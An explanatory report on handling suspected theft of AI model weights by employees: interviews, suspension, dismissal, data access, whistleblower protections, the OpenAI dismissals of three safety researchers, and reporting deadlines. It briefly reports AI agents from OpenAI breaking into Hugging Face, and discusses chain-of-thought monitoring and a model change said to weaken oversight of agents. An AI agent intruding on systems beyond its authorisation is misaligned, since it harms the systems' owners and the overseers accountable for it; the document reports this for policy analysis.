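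A developer should keep any confidentiality order narrow, give it an end date and record the reason for it. For example, it could ask a witness not to discuss the storage records shown in their interview with anyone except a lawyer, a union representative or a government agency until October 30. This protects the technical evidence and still lets the witness discuss pay, hours or their own treatment. Whistleblowing laws also limit such orders.

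### Who may sit beside the suspect

In the United States, a unionized employee can ask for a representative at any interview they reasonably believe could lead to discipline. Employers don't have to tell employees about this right, called a *Weingarten* right. If the employee asks, the employer can agree, end the interview, or let the employee choose between continuing alone and stopping, according to the NLRB's *Weingarten Rights*. The right does not cover employees questioned only as witnesses.

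Employees without a union do not have this right. The same NLRB page mentions an effort by the general counsel to extend it to them, but Carey's 2026 list of priorities does not include one.

British workers can bring a colleague or a union representative to a formal disciplinary meeting, even if their workplace has no union. The right does not cover investigation meetings, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Acas, the public body that advises on British workplace disputes, says in a new draft code that it is good practice to consider requests for a companion at those meetings. A developer could agree but ask for a companion who has no access to the weights and is not a witness.

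### Suspending and dismissing

A company can more easily justify suspending a researcher's access to model weights than suspending the researcher from work. It can generally decide who may use its systems, and a researcher who loses access for a day still has a job and a salary. Sending the researcher home is more serious, especially in Germany, where employees normally have a right to do their work as well as to be paid for it.

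The current Acas code advises employers to keep suspensions short, review them regularly and make clear that they are not a punishment, according to the law firm Wrigleys. The draft code is stricter, according to DLA Piper's *Acas publishes consultation on updated UK draft Code of Practice*, and would allow suspension only to meet a legal requirement or to protect specific interests, such as an investigation in which evidence could be damaged. Suspending someone who could delete logs or copy more weights would probably meet that test. The consultation ended on September 23, 2026, and the draft will replace the 2015 code only if it is approved, according to Capsticks' *Acas consultation on draft Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures* (2026).

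Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without proving anything, unless the reason is unlawful or a contract gives more protection. A company in San Francisco could dismiss a researcher on a reasonable suspicion of theft. But it must pay all final wages immediately and can't withhold them until the researcher returns a laptop.

A British employer can fairly dismiss an employee for theft without proving it, but under the test from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978) it must genuinely believe that the employee did it, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. The employer should also tell the employee the allegations, show them the evidence, listen to their reply and offer an appeal. The new draft of the Acas code keeps these principles, according to Freeths' *Draft Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures*. A tribunal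 can raise an employee's compensation by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably ignores the code.

British employees currently need two years' service to bring most unfair dismissal claims. This requirement falls to six months on January 1, 2027, which will matter at AI companies that have hired much of their staff recently.

German law allows dismissal on strong suspicion alone, but the employer must first hear the employee's explanation and consult the works council. A dismissal without consulting the council is void. An employer who wants to dismiss someone immediately must do so within two weeks of learning the decisive facts. Investigators can take time to establish those facts, but if the employer then waits a month to see whether a buyer appears, it can no longer dismiss the person immediately.

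### The suspect's right to see the file

Under the EU and UK GDPR, employees can ask for a copy of the personal data their employer holds about them. The employer normally has one month to answer and can take up to two more if the request is complex. A suspect's data might include access logs, investigators' messages about them and the results of an AI search. The right covers only the suspect's own data, so the employer can often remove a witness's name or a description of how an alarm works.

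A thief could request their personal data to find out whether an inquiry exists. In Britain, the employer may withhold data if releasing it would be likely to hinder the detection of a crime. It must judge each piece of data separately, because this exemption does not cover a whole file. The employer has much less reason for secrecy once the suspect knows about the inquiry. Privileged legal advice is also exempt from disclosure.

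California gives employees similar access under its Consumer Privacy Act, usually within 45 days. Employees there can also inspect their personnel files within 30 days, but not records about the investigation of a possible crime. German employees can bring a works council member when they read their personnel files. US federal law gives employees of private companies no general right of access.

### Two researchers and two phones

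Suppose two researchers, one in London and one in San Francisco, have each read a different half of a one-terabyte weight file. Logs show that on the same night each researcher's work laptop copied 500 gigabytes to a connected phone, and badge records put both researchers at their desks. The evidence against them is equally strong, and the two phones together may hold a complete model, so the response team wants to examine both.

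The team can immediately cut both researchers' access to weights and preserve the work laptops. It cannot take either researcher's phone by force, guess a passcode or use a saved password to open an online backup. It should approach both researchers at the same time, since one could warn the other. 9 a.m. in San Francisco is usually 5 p.m. in London, so both are likely to be at work then.

The developer can make the same request in both cities. It should ask the owner to unlock the phone and let an outside examiner look for very large files and signs of recent deletion. The examiner can easily find a 500-gigabyte file without opening messages or photos. If the file isn't there, the researcher may have moved it, so the examiner can look for traces of a transfer.

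In San Francisco, the request probably falls within section 980's exception for misconduct inquiries, as long as nobody asks for account passwords. If the researcher refuses, the company could legally dismiss them based on the logs and badge records. Dismissal would not recover the phone, so the company might do better to keep the researcher suspended with pay and ask a court to order an inspection.

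Before searching a London researcher's personal device, the company should record its legitimate interest, assess the impact and explain why searching the work laptop isn't enough. It should not rely on the researcher's agreement alone. If the researcher refuses, the company can continue with the evidence it has, hold a formal meeting to which the researcher may bring a companion, and then decide. Dismissing the researcher only for refusing would be risky, especially if the contract doesn't mention personal devices. The company also needs a lawful way to transfer the researcher's data before colleagues in California read it.

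The process may take weeks longer in London, but the company has no more power to seize the phone in San Francisco than it does there. The main difference between the two cities is how easily the company can dismiss someone who refuses.

### Should employers have wider powers over weights?

Employers can argue that these laws were written for smaller losses. The supermarket in *López Ribalda* could replace stolen goods, but a developer can't recall a copied model, and a dangerous one could harm people outside the company. A thief needs only an hour or two and a personal phone, the device investigators have least power to search. The US government may polygraph some contractors' staff with access to top-secret information, but a private developer can't routinely test people who could copy a comparably important model. Anthropic recommends stopping even the most trusted insiders, which would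 be difficult without close monitoring.

Employees can reply that wider powers would mostly affect innocent people. In the earlier example of 2,000 staff, a good detector flagged about 20 innocent people for each thief. Polygraphs would add mistakes. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, even under generous assumptions about its accuracy. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while spying for Moscow.

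Employees also have reason to worry about how a company would use what it found. A search for stolen weights could reveal who is organising a union, talking to a journalist or looking for another job. The employer would decide for itself whether the search was necessary. If it can describe any internal document as a security matter, it could also use its search powers against its critics.

The employers' argument is much stronger when applied to the systems that hold weights than to employees' private lives. A developer can already ban personal phones from certain rooms, block data transfers to them and require two people to approve a copy. In the example, blocking the laptops' connection to phones would have prevented the theft without anyone searching a phone. If a copy has already left, the employer needs help quickly, but a judge who can order a search within hours would provide it with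 less risk of abuse than a general power for employers to search their staff.

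## Telling theft from whistleblowing and safety disclosures

An employee who copies documents, sends encrypted messages and talks to outsiders may be stealing from an AI developer, but may also be doing assigned work or making a protected disclosure as a whistleblower. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law forbids an employer to punish. Investigators usually see this activity before they learn its purpose.

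### Why the traces look alike

Suppose three researchers each download 40 reports on a new model one Friday night, then message someone outside the company on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The access log has the same entries for all three. Ana is about to join a rival. Ben believes managers have hidden a dangerous test result and is collecting proof for California's attorney general. Chloe works with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and owes it the reports by Monday.

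Someone who wants to warn about weak security can look even more like a thief, because the simplest way to show that too many people can open a file is to open it. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that the OpenAI staff who complained about wide access to the company's code began warning management before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. An employee checking their claim would have browsed unfamiliar projects, which many detectors flag.

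Secretive behaviour is also weak evidence of theft, because whistleblowers hide what they are doing from their managers, and other people use disappearing messages, which delete themselves after a set time, out of habit. Suppose 60% of thieves and 50% of innocent safety researchers use them. In the earlier example, someone flagged by the detector had a 4% chance of being guilty. Finding disappearing messages on their phone would raise that chance only to about 5%.

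What the person took and who received it are better clues. Ben needs the reports on one test, while a thief who wants the model needs the whole weight file. Chloe's assignment should appear in a contract, a work ticket or her manager's account. But an employee with a real assignment may send more than it covers, and a thief can claim to be a whistleblower, as Nickolas Sharp did after stealing from Ubiquiti.

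### What a mistake costs

A developer that treats a whistleblower as a thief may have to pay damages and may miss the problem the whistleblower was reporting. Employees are often the only people who know how a model behaves before release, and they may not report the next problem if they see a colleague removed for raising concerns. If the developer treats a thief as a whistleblower and doesn't intervene, the thief may take a complete copy of the weights.

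The response team can block a transfer without knowing the motive, and Ben can still speak to the attorney general. Motive matters much more when the company decides whether to read someone's messages, question them or dismiss them, but those decisions can usually wait a day or two. Long restrictions need care because a safety researcher who loses access to the models for months has in effect lost their job, and a court could treat that as retaliation.

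### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on October 1, 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company had been looking for the source of a suspected leak about its models' design. It has not publicly accused any of them of taking weights.

Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, that urged companies to keep AI models' reasoning visible. Many models write out notes, called a chain of thought, as they work through a problem, and people can read these notes to catch misbehaviour. Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

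Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to help read the logs. The most detailed account, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes friction inside OpenAI over METR's access. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak said he had warned that METR would see too little. METR published its findings in late August, according to the Associated Press (2026).

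Balesni was meanwhile seeking an agreement among AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the idea with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it.

On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused. The subject was of public concern. Eight days after the report, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published questions to OpenAI, including one about how "opaque recurrence", a technical change in Astra, would affect oversight of its agents.

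OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked for their Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in those chats. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

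Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, on October 8. The table combines the letter with their posts and statements, including those quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
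|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

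The letter also denies that any of the three was The Information's source. It argues that they had no motive, because the article undermined their own work on an industry agreement. It says OpenAI was writing its policies during the Hugging Face inquiry, and asks the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Korbak and Balesni have both said they believe OpenAI dismissed them for their safety work.

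OpenAI denies this. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the company's first statement accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. On October 9, in a statement Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI alleged "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company added that it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

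A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes OpenAI as alleging a "pattern of misconduct", without details.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, calling the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and wanted answers by November 13. The letter made no findings. By early December, none of the three was known to have sued or filed a complaint with an agency, and no court or agency had published a ruling.

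### What cannot be known from outside

OpenAI may have strong evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect or risking a lawsuit. It questioned other employees in the same inquiry, but the public record shows only three dismissals, which suggests that it saw some difference between those three and the rest. Criticism alone doesn't fully explain the dismissals either. The researchers' letter says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing, and the company did not dismiss them all.

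The researchers base their case on the timing, the lack of written reasons and OpenAI's dismissal of three prominent safety advocates at once. OpenAI's public explanation has also expanded from mishandled information to an undisclosed pattern. The company may have been looking for a better excuse, or it may have disclosed more as criticism mounted. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi is very critical of the company but accepts that it may have legal, ethical and practical reasons to stay silent. Balesni later said that part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation by tired people.

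An outsider would need to see the messages, if they still exist, and the policies as they stood in August. It would also help to know who made the decision and whether other staff had used Signal with METR and kept their jobs. Without these, the public evidence proves neither theft nor retaliation. It does support criticism of the process because, if the researchers' accounts are accurate, OpenAI ended the employment of three researchers without telling them which information they had mishandled.

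OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. He had also written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to protect its weights and other secrets from foreign spies. He said OpenAI told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, cautions that this is only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI had not responded more than a week after he made it public.

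### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect particular people who give particular information to particular recipients. Someone with good intentions can fall outside all of them.

| Law | Who is covered | What they can disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or another such employee with power to investigate or fix the problem |
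| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Suspected violations of any law or regulation | Government agencies, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual, including contractors | Trade secrets, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
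| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Possible violations of securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Staff, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | An internal channel or a public authority; the public under stricter conditions |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and cover-ups, if disclosure is in the public interest | The employer, a lawyer or a listed regulator; others under stricter conditions |

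SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, whether or not the danger is illegal. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. The law separately requires developers to report incidents to the state.

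If a covered employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is demanding, but a developer with a clear log of stolen files could meet it more easily than one relying on a general loss of trust.

Section 1102.5 covers far more people but requires a suspected violation of law. A safety complaint can qualify if it alleges that a large developer broke its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires such developers to follow theirs. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, the law presumes retaliation until the employer gives a legitimate reason. However, the section does not stop employers from acting against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

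Neither California law lists METR, Greenblatt or a newspaper as a recipient. The three OpenAI researchers could probably seek protection for warnings they gave senior managers, if they reasonably believed that unreadable reasoning created a catastrophic risk. For their conversations with METR, the better defence is that OpenAI had assigned the work. Whether they stayed within the assignment is disputed, and outsiders cannot judge it.

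The federal immunity in section 1833(b) prevents criminal charges and lawsuits under trade secret law, but it doesn't forbid dismissal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees from an employee who received no notice.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, for example by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule therefore limits what a company can tell witnesses in a theft inquiry. In 2015 KBR, the contractor whose internal inquiry featured in the privilege ruling, paid the SEC $130,000 because it had made witnesses sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed their interviews without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had silenced, but it treated the wording itself as a violation.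 An AI developer's confidentiality orders should therefore say in writing that people remain free to contact government agencies.

In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. The terms they described included a requirement to get approval before making federal disclosures, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The company says it has since corrected the terms.

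#### Europe and Britain

The EU whistleblower directive has fully covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, through the national laws that put it into effect. To be protected, a whistleblower must reasonably believe the information is true. They can normally go public only if they have reported to an authority and seen no proper action within three months, or sometimes six. They can go public sooner if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to the authority would be futile or risk retaliation. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had another good reason for its actions.

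In Britain, a worker needs no minimum length of service to claim unfair dismissal for whistleblowing, and compensation has no cap. A confidentiality clause has no effect if it would prevent a protected disclosure. Because British law covers danger to anyone's health or safety, a researcher in London may have protection for a warning about conduct that breaks no AI rule. Telling a journalist or an outside evaluator is much riskier because the worker must generally meet several further tests, including that they were not acting for personal gain and that it was reasonable to tell someone outside the company.

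### The pending federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a danger. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's own boss among the permitted recipients of these reports. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

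The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defines a security weakness to include any lapse that could let someone steal AI technology. That definition would cover Aschenbrenner's memo, if he has described it correctly. Under the Act, a developer would have to be especially careful about investigating an employee who had recently tested how easily someone could steal the weights.

LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks the bill's most important feature is that it protects warnings about danger even when the employee can't point to a broken law. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) objects to the requirement that the company have failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. The bill doesn't define the phrase, and an employee may know that a model is dangerous without knowing what managers have done about it.

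If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses after the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Grassley is a Republican, but the bill has sponsors from both parties.

Legal protection also depends on proof, which can be hard to get. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who support stronger laws, argue that almost nobody can prove whether such a dismissal was retaliation. An employer with an honest reason may struggle to prove it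 too.

### Could taking the weights ever be protected?

An employee would have the best case for protection if they gave weights in confidence to a government official because the model itself was evidence of a crime. Suppose managers have secretly trained a model to design weapons, falsified the test results and ordered staff to delete the model on Monday. An engineer with permission to read the weights copies them to an encrypted drive and hands it directly to a federal investigator.

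Section 1833(b) might protect the engineer from trade secret charges and lawsuits. It would not necessarily protect them from a claim for breach of contract. It also explicitly does not excuse unlawful access to material, so an engineer who borrowed a colleague's password to reach the file would be in a far worse position. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee said he had taken company documents only to give them to his lawyer. A Massachusetts federal court refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset, because he had not yet proved facts that would entitle him to immunity, and it ordered him to return the documents.

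The amount taken also matters. Mary Cafasso copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files from a defence contractor before suing it for fraud against the government. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that, even if the law excused some copying by whistleblowers, she would have to show that hers was reasonably necessary, and it found her copying far too broad. A one-terabyte weight file is about 90 times as large as what Cafasso took, but it is a single item and might be the only one that matters.

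English courts treat a whistleblower's disclosure separately from how they gathered the evidence for it. A computing teacher who thought his school's network was insecure broke into it to prove the point, then told the head. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that the law protected his disclosure but not the break-in. The EU's whistleblowing directive similarly protects people who acquire information for a report, unless acquiring it was itself a crime.

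An engineer can nearly always prove their claim without copying the weights. Test results, training instructions and the order to delete the model would show what managers did. A hash value, which is one line of text, would identify the exact file, so an official could demand that file and check that the company had handed over the right one. If deletion is hours away, a lawyer can ask the authorities to order the company to preserve the model. The argument for copying weights is therefore strong only if the model is essential evidence, its destruction is imminent and no official can act in time. Even then, the legal outcome would be uncertain, because no published ruling deals with weights.

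Posting the weights online, keeping them at home as insurance or giving them to a rival would fail almost all of these tests. The American laws in the table also don't protect disclosures to an outside evaluator or journalist. An employee who posts the weights online may sincerely want to warn the public, but doing so gives the dangerous model to everyone who downloads the file.

### Screening every case

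Whenever the response team opens a case, it should determine whether the activity could be part of a report of danger or wrongdoing, or of assigned work. An employment lawyer can lead this check, looking for recent complaints by the suspect, current projects with outsiders and any approvals to share material. Because the team does this in every case, the check itself doesn't reveal who has complained.

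The check must not become a search for whistleblowers. Whoever runs the company's reporting channel should tell the lawyer only whether an independent review is needed, and should not share the contents of any report with the investigators. If investigators come across messages to a regulator or a personal lawyer, they should stop reading and pass them to a lawyer outside the case. Emergency containment goes ahead in the meantime, but the team doesn't interview the suspect until someone has answered the screening question.

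If the answer is "yes" or "perhaps", the company should get approval from a reviewer independent of the managers the employee has criticised before it searches messages, interviews the employee or dismisses them. An outside lawyer who reports to a board committee would be suitable. The reviewer should be able to stop a dismissal, since an adviser managers can ignore offers little protection. According to Korbak, OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. It is unclear whether anyone outside the safety and security departments had reviewed the evidence first.

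The reviewer then puts the dates in order. A case that began with an alert before the employee complained is easier to defend than one in which the complaint came first. The reviewer should also check whether people who did the same thing were treated differently. Suppose 12 researchers used Signal with an outside evaluator, four of them had criticised the company, and the company dismissed three of the 12, all critics. If it had chosen at random, the chance of picking three critics would be just under 2%. The critics may have shared more sensitive material than the others, but the company should be able to show that they did.

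#### Rules for working with outside evaluators

A developer needs written rules on sharing information with outside evaluators before the work begins. The rules should name the staff who may speak to each organisation, the material they may share, the approved channels and a person who can resolve unclear cases the same day. When Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's in October 2026, it told its employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures. Rules like this let researchers know what they may share and help investigators tell whether someone has broken them.

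In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo Research's agreement lets it discuss confidential matters only with authorised staff and requires it to keep a record of formal conversations. Such records can clear an honest researcher, which disappearing messages can't. But they also make it easier for a company to find out who told an evaluator something embarrassing. Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much access Apollo had.

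Employees therefore need a confidential channel for raising concerns, one their managers can't read, in addition to the recorded channel for routine work. Wang has said she worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really happening.

#### Giving the employee a reason

Before a company dismisses someone, it should give the reason in writing and listen to the reply. The notice can be short. For example, the company could write that the employee sent an architecture diagram to an outside researcher through Signal on September 12, and name the rule that forbids sharing such diagrams. It needn't include the diagram or reveal how it found out. A specific accusation lets an innocent employee produce an approval that investigators missed. If the employee chooses to share the notice, colleagues also learn what the rules forbid.

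Lawyers may advise against giving specific reasons in the notice, because anything in it can appear in a lawsuit. Aschenbrenner's account of what OpenAI told him made the company look worse, and thezvi suggests that the experience may have made it more guarded in 2026. But vague reasons are risky too, because if the company's explanation changes later, a court may infer that the first one was false.

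A thief could try to exploit the screening by filing a safety complaint just before copying the weights. The complaint would bring in an independent reviewer and might delay dismissal by a few days, but it would not restore the thief's access or excuse the copying. The company should still investigate the complaint, because the safety problem it describes may be real.

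## Reporting the theft to police, regulators and courts

A developer that thinks an employee has stolen its weights may need the police to search a home, a judge to order the return of a laptop, or a government to watch for the model abroad. It may also have a legal duty to report the loss. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI require developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The duties most likely to apply first are those under EU law, stock market rules and personal data laws.

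### Duties and deadlines

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Is suspicion enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour warning, police or another suitable authority | No, the period starts on discovery |
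| RAISE Act (New York), from January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour warning, as in California | Yes, a reasonable belief is enough, but it must include the injury |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Five days after learning of the model's involvement | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Probably, if a theft is reasonably likely |
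| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days after deciding that it is material | The public, through an SEC filing | No, but the company can't put off the decision |
| EU and UK GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection regulator; also the people affected if the risk is high | Not quite, the company must be reasonably certain |
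| California's data breach law | Theft of certain unencrypted personal details, such as a name with a Social Security number | 30 days after discovery | Residents affected; also the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Yes, a reasonable belief is enough |
| CIRCIA (US), once its final rule takes effect | A substantial cyber incident at a covered critical infrastructure company | 72 hours | CISA | Yes, a reasonable belief is enough |

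SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Legislators added that condition by amendment, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The 24-hour reporting rule covers only critical safety incidents, so it does not apply to a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered theft or "escape" of a model that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed, as San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* explains. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's injury condition but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according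 to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both states also impose indirect duties. Large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks that cover the security of unreleased weights. A developer whose framework promises to tell the government about any theft could therefore break the law by staying silent. Developers also may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so one that knows a dangerous model has been stolen can't keep assuring the public that its weights are safe.

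#### The EU's five days

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, even if no one has been harmed. The code is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Act still requires those that have not signed the code to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against developers since August 2, 2026.

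The code is less clear about suspected theft than the table can show. It applies when a developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to a breach, which is slightly different from suspecting that a breach took place. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which takes priority over the code, lists harms such as death and damage to property but not theft. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a theft that caused none of these harms. But the code explicitly names stolen weights, so a signatory would take a considerable risk by making this argument.

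The first report covers the dates, the chain of events, the model, any harm and the developer's response. The developer can mark missing details as unknown and does not have to name a suspect. It then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can resolve an incident without recovering the copy, as long as it has taken steps to repair the harm where possible and to reduce the remaining risk.

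#### Listed companies and personal data

The SEC introduced Item 1.05 in 2023. Constangy's *SEC adopts new rule on cybersecurity risk management disclosure* quotes its definition of a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality of the information they hold. An employee's unauthorised copying of model weights fits this definition. The company has four days to report the incident after deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*.

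The theft of one model may be material for a company that sells little else, but it is less clearly material for Alphabet, Google's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising. Only the US Attorney General can delay the SEC filing on national security or public safety grounds, so a request from an FBI agent is not enough to delay it. The rule may change. The SEC asked for comments on it in January 2026, and ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that five business associations asked the SEC in April to rescind Item 1.05.

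Data protection law may apply to stolen weights because models memorise some of their training data, and people can sometimes extract personal details such as names or phone numbers. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A theft of weights may therefore be a personal data breach, depending on how easily the thief could extract such data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to regulators to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so a developer's duty to report depends on whether those changes are in force.

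The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) does not require anyone to report incidents until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA sent a draft of the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, according to *CISA Submits Final CIRCIA Rule for OMB Review* (Leslie, 2026). The version CISA proposed in 2024 would have covered many large information technology companies, which could include AI developers.

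Contracts can add deadlines. American defence contractors must report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects certain defence information, and insurers often require prompt notice of a loss.

#### One theft, worked through

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer with users in Europe confirms at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027 that an employee has copied the complete weights of a frontier model. The weights could reveal personal data, and nobody has been hurt. On Wednesday the company decides that the theft is material.

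- Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m.: the GDPR report is due. So is a CIRCIA report, if the final rule is in effect and covers the company.
- Saturday, March 6: the EU code's first report is due.
- Tuesday, March 9: the SEC filing is due, and the theft becomes public.
- Wednesday, March 31: notices to Californians are due, but only if the employee also took personal details that the state's law covers.

If the company already had strong evidence on Friday, February 26, the EU code's five days arguably began then and end on March 3.

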